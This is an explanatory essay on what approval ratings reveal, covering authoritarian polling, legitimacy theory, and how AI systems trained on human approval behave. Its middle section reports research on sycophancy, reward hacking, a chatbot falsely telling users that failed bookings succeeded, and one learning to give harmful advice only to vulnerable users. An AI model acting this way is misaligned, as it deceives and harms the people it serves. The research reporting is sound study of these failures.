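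The researchers' figures on protest are harder to dismiss as undercounting, since the list produced a higher number than the direct question. Of the people who said directly that they would not protest, 8% gave fear of the consequences as their reason. On the list, nearly 40% of respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. But some of the difference may come from the wording. The direct question made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies, while the researchers used a separate list for each reason, so someone with both motives could agree with both.

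Other list experiments in China have found gaps of four to 28 points. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2023) found that 90% of Chinese internet users said directly that they trusted the central government, compared with 77% on the list, though the margin of error on the list figure ran from 56% to 97%. For local government, the gap was only five points. This suggests that people are more careful about what they say of Beijing, which may explain some of its lead over the townships in the Harvard survey.

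Even so, fear can't easily explain everything in the Harvard results. In 2003, 52% of respondents told interviewers they were dissatisfied with their township government. Satisfaction rose most among poorer people and people in inland regions, while the government was extending health insurance and pensions to them. The share of the population with health insurance rose from 43% in 2006 to 95% in 2011. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that satisfaction responds to real changes in people's lives, and warn that it could fall if growth slows or pollution gets worse.

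Chinese approval ratings are therefore probably too high, though nobody knows by how much, but their rises and falls are still informative. The same seems true in Russia. Between June 2021 and June 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin's support rose by 15 points both when people were asked directly (69% to 84%) and on the list of historical leaders (48% to 63%). In 2024 the Levada Center, which ran these surveys, still reported 85–87% approval, according to iStories (2024), a Russian investigative news site.

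### How a high rating can hide opposition

Where people are afraid to criticise the government, a high rating can mislead the government as well as outsiders. Kuran argued that many people will express opposition only if enough others already do, which helps to explain why regimes that look stable can collapse quickly.

Suppose ten people all privately oppose their government. The first will say so whatever happens. The second and third will speak only if two others already have, the fourth if three have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only the first person speaks, and a poll shows 90% approval. Now suppose the second person becomes slightly braver and needs only one other critic. She speaks, so the third person does too, then the fourth, until all ten have spoken and approval is zero. Nobody has changed their mind about the government. The earlier poll would also have shown 90%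 if nine of the ten had truly approved.

Published ratings may also make criticism feel riskier by suggesting that nearly everybody else is content. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) ran experiments to test the related idea that an autocrat gains support when people think he is already popular. A ruler who believed this would have a reason to publish high ratings and suppress low ones.

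Sincere approval is also weaker evidence about a government that voters cannot remove. If the government keeps its failures out of the news and bans rival parties, people have little to compare it with. They may approve of it and might still prefer another if they could see one at work. Whether even well-informed approval would give such a government the right to rule is a separate question.

### What ratings do well

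Pollsters measure approval often. Levada has asked about Putin every month since 1999. If a government introduces a bad policy, monthly figures can show its rating dropping in time for it to reverse the policy before the next election. A drop also gives opposition parties and journalists a reason to look for what went wrong.

Polls of all adults also include people who did not vote. If 60 of every 100 adults vote, the election result does not show what the other 40 want. Some people refuse to be polled, though, and those who avoid politics may be especially likely to. In Frye's surveys between 2020 and 2022, about half of the people approached took part.

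Putin's approval rating in Russia fell from 86% in January 2015 to 63% in November 2020, so ratings can warn of discontent even where voters have little chance of removing the president. A government can use ratings this way without trying to maximise them. When its rating falls suddenly, it can look for the cause in waiting times, wrong decisions and prices. It should be much more careful about dropping a policy just because it is unpopular, especially one like the reservoir, whose benefits people have not yet had a chance to see.

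## What does an AI system learn when human approval is its reward?

Training an AI system on people's ratings makes it more likely to give answers that people rate highly. It can therefore learn to pander like a mayor seeking re-election, without having any ambition. Most highly rated answers are clear and correct, but some agree with the user's mistakes or hide failures from the user. In one experiment, a chatbot trained on simulated users' ratings learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% of users who would reward it for doing so, while giving the rest sensible advice.

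### How ratings train a chatbot

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then on examples of good answers. After that, they usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps.

In the first step, people compare answers. A woman might ask a benefits chatbot whether she can keep her payments while she spends six weeks abroad. One answer says yes and wishes her a lovely trip. The other explains that payments stop after four weeks and that she must report the trip. A rater picks the answer they think is better, and the developers collect many thousands of such choices.

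In the second step, the developers train another model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the usual formula turns two scores into a prediction:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two answers have the same score, the chance is 50%. If A scores two points more, it is about 88%.

In the third step, the chatbot answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read most of these answers. Developers can also reward other things. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules, and whether users like them.

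The result can be wrong if the reward model mispredicts what the raters would choose, or if the raters choose badly. A rater who does not know the travel rules could prefer a friendly but wrong answer. In an early experiment, raters rewarded a robotic hand for grasping a ball, and it learned to appear to grasp the ball without doing so.

### What happens when training goes too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage from a reward model's mistakes. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of the raters and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its choices and optimised a chatbot's answers against the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

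The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. For this method, the true score followed the formula:

true score = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's original ones, α is how fast the true score improves at first, and β is how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. If α were 1.2 and β were 0.4, for example, it would be best to pick the top answer out of about 25. Picking the top answer out of about 22,000 would do no better than taking the first one. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

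Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, d × (α − β log d). Larger reward models and more data made the decline gentler, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing. Gao and colleagues also calculated that collecting fresh ratings during training should help. Splitting the same training into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add βd × log k to the true score if α and β stayed the same.

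Luck probably explains part of the curve. Every reward model overrates some answers by chance, and picking the highest score tends to pick those answers. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores, an answer that scores ten points above average is on average only five points better. Luck alone would slow the improvement without reversing it. The reversal probably happens because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when they are too long for anybody to want to read. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised chatbots write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

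Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the pattern as established. The 2022 experiment probably understates the problem in one way, because its stand-in for the raters was right by definition, while real raters can be wrong about what is good for them.

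### When a proxy does harm

Over-optimisation is a form of Goodhart's law, but optimising a proxy hard does not always do harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth tries to identify when it does. He starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which people care about several things, limited resources force them to make trade-offs, and the proxy counts only some of the things they care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising the proxy eventually drives everything it leaves out to its lowest possible level, because any resources still going to those things could be moved to something the proxy counts, which would raise the proxy further.

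Whether that is bad depends on how much the neglected things matter. Imagine a benefits office with 100 staff hours a week. It spends x hours on quick, friendly service, which raises its satisfaction score, and y hours on checking decisions, which claimants cannot see. Let the true value of its work be x + 12√y, so that the first few hours of checking matter most:

| Hours on friendly service | Hours on checking | True value |
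|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 132 |
| 64 | 36 | 136 |
| 84 | 16 | 132 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The satisfaction score rises with each row of the table. The office also gets better at first, because it had been checking more than it needed to, but it then gets worse and ends well below where it began.

Neth proposes two conditions. Under Minimal Balance, the best possible arrangement keeps at least one neglected thing above its minimum, so maximising the proxy cannot produce the best result. Under Actual Balance, at least one neglected thing is above its minimum today, and every arrangement that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would have. The office in the table meets both conditions. An office with idle staff, spending 40 hours on service and 4 on checking, would meet only the first. Its work would be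 worth 64, and maximising the satisfaction score would raise that to 100, short of the possible 136. If an hour of friendly service were always worth more than an hour of checking, neither condition would hold and the proxy would do no harm.

Neth rejects the condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used, partly because it requires that things could get worse without limit. Neth's own conditions need only the modest assumption that the neglected things matter, but they concern only the long run, so they do not show how soon the harm starts.

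Neth also doubts there is an easy remedy. Officials could switch proxies as the old one fails, but to choose the right replacement they would have to measure what was too hard to measure in the first place. They could use several proxies, but all of them may leave out the same thing. They could also stop pursuing a proxy as soon as matters get worse, which Neth finds plausible for public policy. That works if they notice in time, which is difficult when a wrong decision takes months to come to light.

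### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it. They repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a famous poem, although they could name the poet when asked directly. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked if the chatbot was sure, one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

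To find out whether raters encouraged AI systems to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. They used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But people also preferred truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

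A second test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters usually preferred the explained correction too, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters could not look anything up, and they did not hold the misconceptions themselves. People who did might have chosen the false answer more often.

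Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on the chatbot's sycophancy. Reinforcement learning increased two kinds of sycophancy, while picking the best of up to 32 answers reduced two. The chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human approval cannot be the only cause.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the cause by testing 13 versions of five model families, published at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a correct answer when the user objected. Every version with further training did so at least sometimes. If the user named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This shows that developers introduce the habit after the first stage, but it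 does not prove that approval is the cause, because further training includes learning from example answers as well as from people's preferences.

The effect of sycophancy on users is less clear. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticised researchers for calling answers sycophantic without measuring how people perceive them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues did study the effect on people, judging by the title of their paper, "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence", which is cited in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). Prosocial intentions are plans to do something for other people, such as apologising after a quarrel. If users harmed in these ways still rate sycophantic answers highly, their ratings will train the next version to be sycophantic too.

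### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI found that its users' approval could mislead it. On 24 and 25 April it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, and it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The signal seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings, and it thought the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had worsened the sycophancy in some cases.

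OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour went against OpenAI's published rules, which have a section on avoiding sycophancy.

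OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It admitted in its first explanation, quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to test for sycophancy, to give more weight to expert testers, and to block a release because of the model's behaviour even when user trials look good. That last promise matters most, because a trial that measures whether users like a model will favour one that flatters them.

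### A chatbot that singled out vulnerable users

AI companies like user ratings because they are free and can help tailor a chatbot to each person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what could go wrong in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to simulate its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising.

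The experiments used four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different openings. In the first, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds. In the second, users asked it to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it themselves, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the third, it learned to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, it learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme.

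Most real people would not thank a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first test with a group of users in which only 2% would. The descriptions of those users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to give them harmful advice and behave properly with the others, even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

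Some invented numbers show why ratings reward this. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable. Sensible advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement pleases 10% and 90%:

| What the chatbot does | Ordinary users pleased | Vulnerable users pleased | Overall satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 784 of 980 | 4 of 20 | 78.8% |
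| Encourages everyone | 98 of 980 | 18 of 20 | 11.6% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 784 of 980 | 18 of 20 | 80.2% |

The chatbot gets the highest satisfaction score by targeting vulnerable people. A manager would see a 1.4-point gain and have no reason to suspect that the chatbot was harming 20 people.

Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. A chatbot trained on its own users' ratings can learn about them from what they tell it, and a government's chatbot might also have their records.

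These results come from simulated users and models that are small by today's standards, and the researchers admit that the third kind of conversation was unrealistic. But the same thing happened with a different family of models, including one more than three times as large. The result also requires only a few people to rate badly. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which chatbots trained on human feedback misled real people about whether answers were correct.

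### Have the remedies worked?

The remedies tested so far have helped only partly. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that the Claude 2 reward model scored. The chatbot's answers became less sycophantic than with the ordinary reward model, but a hypothetical perfect rater would have reduced sycophancy much more.

Williams and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. The examples did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on those tests. The tests were of little use anyway, since they often showed no change after the harmful training and showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

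The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking test the chatbot went from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to trying to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. That is harder to catch, since a helpful travel agent might mention the weather too.

One remedy may also not work for every kind of sycophancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three supposed kinds across 948 situations in which a user put social pressure on a model. Software could identify the kind from the text alone only 57.8% of the time, but the three were perfectly distinguishable in the model's internal calculations. A developer who suppressed one kind could therefore leave the others in place without noticing. Results from Yao and colleagues suggest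 that sycophancy was still widespread in open models in 2026, though closed models may do better or worse.

### Satisfying preferences that the system can change

Even a perfect reward model would face another problem, because conversations with an AI system can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically. The usual model of an AI system's decisions has a single reward function, a rule that gives each action a value. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

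Their main example is a man called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist. From then on he rates each one +100. Over ten days, with doing nothing worth zero, the value of showing him conspiracy theories every day depends on whose opinion counts:

| Whose opinion counts | Value over ten days |
|---|---|
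| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is on each day | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it has at least three days to do it. Judging the system by Bob's final preferences is worse, because it can then score higher by changing him even in one day. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human feedback resembles this second case. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so if it changes their minds, they rate it according to their new views.

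Always following Bob's original preferences isn't safe either. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would steer him back to his old beliefs even if he later came to his senses. Following someone's original preferences can also make him miserable. Another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

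Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible meanings of "satisfy people's preferences", including the three in Bob's table, and found a flaw in each. The other five were:

- Use the preferences people would have had without the system. This rules out helping them to improve on those preferences, and the system can still influence them.
- Follow their preferences from day to day, but forbid the system to change them. Often this leaves it nothing to do.
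- Consider only the next step. A website that does this may still show clickbait, which gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later.
- Choose the preferences that seem right. Somebody then has to decide which those are.
- Act only when every version of the person would prefer that to doing nothing. In Bob's case no action qualifies.

The same reasoning applies to preference shaping in public services. A claimant who believes that a decision should take two weeks might rate a slow benefits office 4 out of 10 every month. If the office's chatbot persuaded her that twelve weeks is normal, she might give 2 in the month it argued with her and 7 in each month after that. Over H months her ratings would add up to 4H without the persuasion and 7H − 5 with it, so persuasion would produce a higher total from the second month, even though the office would not have decided her claim any sooner.

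Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version of this for simple cases. If changing people's preferences would raise their long-run average rating above what it could be without the change, a system that looks far enough ahead will change them. The proof assumes that the system knows exactly how people's preferences work, which no real system does, and the paper's examples are deliberately simple. Knowing less might make a real system worse at influencing people, but it would not remove the incentive.

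Forbidding all influence would be a mistake. Teachers and therapists change what people want, often for the better, and so would a chatbot that helped someone give up smoking. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example could equally describe a change that most people would welcome. A smoker, for instance, might resent the first week of advice and be grateful afterwards. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without a perfect theory of how to do it. But if a council's chatbot raised satisfaction by changing what residents wanted, the council could not tell from the ratings whether residents would welcome the change. It would have to read the conversations and ask residents whether they had known what the chatbot was doing.

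## Is approval the same as consent?

Approval is a favourable judgement of a government, while consent is a person's own act of authorising it. If a surgeon operating on a woman's knee also removes an ugly mole without asking, she may be delighted with the result, but she did not consent to it. Another patient may sign the consent form, get an infection and regret the operation, but his signature still gave the surgeon permission to operate.

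The distinction between approval and consent is harder to apply to governments, because hardly anyone formally agrees to be governed. Philosophers call a government legitimate if it is morally justified in making and enforcing laws, and they disagree about whether this requires consent, approval or a power to challenge the people in charge. Many social scientists follow the sociologist Max Weber and call a government legitimate if its subjects believe that it is. Surveys can measure that belief, but they can't show whether it gives anyone a right to rule.

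### Consent as an act

In the classic argument for consent, the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke reasoned that because people are naturally free and equal, nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. In his account, people first agree unanimously to form a community. The majority then decides for everyone, since illness, business and differences of opinion make it nearly impossible to get everybody's consent to each law. Someone who loses a vote has therefore still consented to the procedure, even if he hates the result.

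People born under an existing government never made such an agreement, and Locke thought that a father could not make it for his son. Each person has to consent on coming of age, either expressly or tacitly. Express consent is an explicit promise, and it makes someone a permanent member of the society. People consent tacitly by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or merely travelling on its highways. Tacit consent obliges them to obey the laws until they leave, but it does not make them members, even if they stay all their lives.

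Most people have never made an explicit promise to their government, so on Locke's account they seem more like lodgers than members. Tacit consent, by contrast, is too easy to give. A traveller who hates the king consents as fully as one who loves him, so every government has the tacit consent of everyone in its territory, however badly it rules. Layman (2016), in *Two Concepts of Consent in Locke's Political Theory*, finds a second idea in Locke, in which consent is a continuing feature of political relationships rather than a single act that comes before them.

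Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), accepted that the first governments must have rested on agreement. But he thought that many later ones began when an ambitious man at the head of an army or faction seized power over a people a hundred times more numerous than his supporters. Such a man stays in power by preventing his enemies from learning their own numbers. Even those who help him may wish for his fall, and only their ignorance of each other's intentions keeps him safe. Kuran gave a similar account of hidden opposition more than two centuries later.

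Hume also attacked the idea of tacit consent. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. It would be absurd to claim that this man accepts the captain's authority by staying on board.

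*Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), by the American philosopher A. John Simmons, sets out conditions under which silence counts as consent. If a committee chair proposes moving next week's meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections, members who say nothing have agreed, because they know she is asking them, they have time to answer, and they can object easily and without terrible consequences. Living in a country meets almost none of these conditions, because nobody asks, there is no deadline, and the way to object is to emigrate. Simmons concluded that very few people have consented to their governments, with immigrants who swear an oath of citizenship among the likely exceptions. He still thought that people have other moral reasons to obey many laws, such as those against murder.

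Voting looks like a better way to signal consent, and Ward considers whether it can do so in *Consent and Voting*. One difficulty is that the government will rule people whether or not they vote, so someone may vote only to get the less bad of two rulers. Other philosophers appeal to what reasonable people would agree to if asked. Ward quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

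A few philosophers deny that consent has to be an act. MacDougall, in *Consent, epistemic equity and a revised theory of legitimacy*, treats it as a combination of three mental states: recognition, trust and willingness. If he is right, some favourable attitudes towards a government would amount to consent. But a patient who trusts her surgeon and is privately willing to have a mole removed would still expect him to ask first, which suggests that consent requires more than a favourable attitude.

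### The best case for approval

If legitimacy requires an act of consent and Simmons is right that few people have performed one, almost no government is legitimate. The political philosopher Amanda Greene avoids this conclusion by giving weight to people's actual judgements. In *Legitimacy and democracy* (2014), she argues that a political order is legitimate to the degree that its subjects widely consent to it because of how well it governs. By consent she means voluntary acceptance, which needs no oath or ceremony. People accept their government voluntarily if their own assessment of it leads them to accept it.

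Greene developed this into what she calls the quality consent theory in a 2016 chapter, *Consent and Political Legitimacy*. Political rulers claim, at a minimum, to provide basic security for all their subjects, and in her theory acceptance doesn't count if it rests on a judgement that conflicts with this claim. A man who supports his government because it drives his neighbours from their homes adds nothing to its legitimacy, and neither does someone who obeys out of fear. If 90 of every 100 people accept a government, but 15 of them do so out of fear and another 10 because it persecutes others, only 65 count.

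The theory has advantages over Locke's. Existing states can satisfy it, and it depends on what people think, not on what a philosopher believes they would agree to. It also allows for degrees. Because Greene separates legitimacy from justice, people's acceptance of an order still matters when that order is unjust in some ways. *Critical Responsiveness* (Rossi 2024) discusses a later article in which Greene argues that a government whose subjects share its values can keep order with little brutality or intimidation. That brings the state closer to a voluntary association, such as a club whose members obey the rules because they think well of it.

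Greene defends democracy, not dictatorship. She argues that democracy is legitimate because its institutions make governments respond to approval and disapproval, and so give people's actual acceptance priority over other benefits.

An approval rating does not measure consent as Greene understands it. A voter may despise the prime minister and still accept the parliamentary system, perhaps because it lets him vote her out. An elected government could have 45% approval while 85% of citizens accept the political order. A satisfaction score is an even worse measure of consent, since someone can be pleased with the passport service and have no opinion about whether the state should rule them. To apply Greene's theory, a pollster would have to ask people whether they accept the political system, why they do, and whether they feel able to say otherwise.

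Another problem is how approval could justify the state's rule to someone who does not approve. Song argues in *Legitimacy as Affirmation* that citizens who affirm their state's right to rule cannot coherently reject it. That may be true, but it gives a woman who has never affirmed that right no reason to accept it. Her neighbours' good opinion of a surgeon would not entitle him to operate on her. Locke could at least tell her that she had agreed to let the majority decide. Greene can reply that legitimacy belongs to the whole political order and comes in degrees, so one dissenter reduces it only slightly. Insisting that the state be justified to every person would again require unanimity, which no state has.

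### The power to challenge

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that good treatment cannot make a government legitimate, even if people welcome it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argues that a state can coerce people without subjecting them to its will if they share equally in controlling those in power. He draws on the republican tradition that runs from ancient Rome to the American Revolution, in which a free person is someone not at the mercy of another. A slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still a slave, because the master could change his mind.

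Pettit illustrates the difference between approval and control with an example from 1766. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the American colonists hated and had complained about. At the same time, it passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed full power to make laws binding them. A survey would probably have found the colonists more satisfied with their taxes, but Parliament had given up none of its power, and its claim to that power enraged them.

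In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit extends the argument from kind rulers to reliably virtuous ones. They might still become corrupt or weak, and their subjects would depend on this not happening. He also considers a robot with no will of its own that did everything citizens might wish. He doubts that it could keep the law up to date as people's ideas of their interests changed, though this looks less certain now than when he wrote. Even if it could, he argues, citizens would need a way to decide whether to keep the robot. Otherwise, later generations would be subject to the will of those who installed it.

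Consent does not solve the problem either. Pettit gives the example of the slave contract in ancient Rome, in which a foreigner might agree to become a slave to live there. His consent at the start did nothing to protect him from his master afterwards.

Some power over other people is harmless. If you spend too much on impulsive weekends abroad, you might give a friend your passport and tell her to return it only with a week's notice. If she refuses to hand it over on a Friday night, she is not dominating you, because she is following your terms. A state is different because nobody alive set its terms and millions of people share it. Pettit therefore asks for a system that gives everyone equal access to influence and limits the state in ways everyone can accept.

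Pettit tests such a system by asking whether people who lose from a decision have good reason to regard it as tough luck. For example, a council's planning decision might lower the value of your house. You have good reason to see this as tough luck if you had an equal say in electing the council, it gave reasons that would matter to anybody, and you could appeal to an independent tribunal. If the mayor's brother owns the land next door and you cannot appeal, you have good reason to resent the decision. Pettit lists institutions that could pass the test, including competitive elections, limits on the influence of the rich, independent audits and courts, and freedom to protest. He admits that existing democracies only partly achieve this.

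One objection is that one vote in a million gives nobody much control. A woman who is always outvoted is not in the same position as someone who set the terms for his own passport. This is why contestability, the power of people affected by a decision to challenge it before someone who can change it, matters so much to Pettit's theory. A single person can use this power, so she may still win in court even if she loses every election.

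Telling contented people that they are unfree is also uncomfortable. Greene respects their opinion, while Pettit regards living under another's power as an objective condition that people may not notice. Pettit can answer that he is not telling them how to feel. A tenant may be happy with her landlord even if her lease lets him evict her tomorrow.

### Results, procedures and removing rulers

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided legitimacy into two kinds. Input legitimacy comes from people's part in choosing who governs them, and output legitimacy comes from solving their problems. Engel explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that political scientists developed the idea of output legitimacy to defend the European Union, whose institutions had only a weak and partly indirect connection to voters but had created a common market. Others later added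 throughput legitimacy, which concerns how officials make and apply rules.

Output legitimacy depends on whether a government solves problems, not on public approval. A mayor who keeps taxes low by secretly emptying the pension fund may be very popular but have little output legitimacy. Another who builds the right flood defence despite public opposition might have plenty and still lose the next election.

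Engel and his colleagues tested how much people value having a say for its own sake. Participants, mostly students, earned money by doing a tedious task and owed a 30% tax, which went to organisations from a list of ten. By default, chance decided which one received it, but participants could pay for a say in the choice. The more influence they could have, the more they were willing to pay, and the more honestly they paid the tax. However, most participants correctly believed that others would choose organisations they also found acceptable. The researchers concluded that participants wanted a say mainly to get the result they preferred. People with unpopular tastes might have been less keen to pay for a vote, so we can learn little from the experiment about how minorities value a say in government.

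The philosopher Karl Popper had less faith in good results. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that people should ask how to organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule. For him, the great advantage of democracy is that citizens can get rid of a government without bloodshed.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski defended a similarly minimal view in 1999, describing democracy as a system in which citizens choose rulers through competitive elections. He argued that the prospect of winning later can persuade the losers to accept defeat. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that holding office is worth 100 to an opposition party, but only 80 if it has to wait for the next election. With a 40% chance of winning then, waiting is worth:

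0.4 × 80 = 32

Suppose also that a rebellion would succeed half the time and cost the party 30 in deaths and imprisonment. Rebelling is worth:

0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20

The losing party waits for the next election. Without elections, waiting is worth nothing, so the party rebels. A popular dictator may be safe for a while, because a rebellion with only a 10% chance of success is worth −20, which is worse than waiting. But his opponents stay home because they expect to lose, and they may rebel when his popularity falls. This argument doesn't require voters to be wise or well informed, or even to approve of the winner.

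### A popular administrator

Imagine an island with a million adults, ruled by an administrator who took over when the previous one died. He is honest, the hospitals are excellent, and 90% of residents approve of him. There are no elections, and nobody can appeal against his decisions. Suppose too that residents answer polls truthfully, which is much harder to assume in real countries without free elections. The theories give him very different verdicts:

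| Ground of legitimacy | Does he have it? | What would change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Express consent (Locke) | No | A free promise from each adult |
| Tacit consent (Locke) | Yes, from all million adults, including the 100,000 who do not approve | Almost nothing, unless people leave |
| Quality consent (Greene) | Largely, if residents accept the system as well as him | A fall in acceptance, or proof that it rests on fear |
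| Output legitimacy (Scharpf) | Yes | Bad hospitals |
| Input legitimacy (Scharpf) | No | Elections |
| Equal control (Pettit) | No | Elections, courts and audits |
| Peaceful removal (Popper, Przeworski) | No | An election he could lose |

His defenders can point out that elected presidents often govern while half the country disapproves of them, which makes his claim seem stronger. But people who disapprove of a president can campaign against her, take her to court and vote for someone else, while the island's 100,000 can only hope that he changes his mind.

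Suppose a ruler wrongly closes one woman's shop. Greene could say that if he did this often, people would notice and his legitimacy would fall. But if he did it to one person in a thousand, his rating might move by a tenth of a point, and the woman would still have nobody to appeal to. Approval combines everybody's opinions, so it is poor protection for someone whose complaint nobody else shares.

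A popular ruler could turn approval into something more like consent by holding a referendum on whether he should rule for life. If 90% voted yes, they would have authorised his rule. The other 10% would not have, unless they had first agreed to let the majority decide. The vote also would not bind children who grew up later, if Locke is right that parents cannot consent on their children's behalf. And those who had voted yes would no longer have any say, as with a contract to become a slave.

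Suppose a popular ruler dies, his son takes over and closes the hospitals, and approval drops to 30%. Greene would call the son's rule much less legitimate, but the son would still be in office. Pettit points out that a failure such as a severe recession gives people a reason to overthrow the whole system when the state's claim to rule rests on benefits, but a reason to replace only the government when citizens control the state.

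### Approval that rulers produce

So far the islanders' approval has been their own honest opinion, but rulers can influence opinions. The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a state must at least offer its subjects a justification that makes sense to them, a requirement he called the basic legitimation demand. He added the critical theory principle, quoted by Rossi, which says that people's acceptance of the justification does not count if the coercive power it defends made them accept it.

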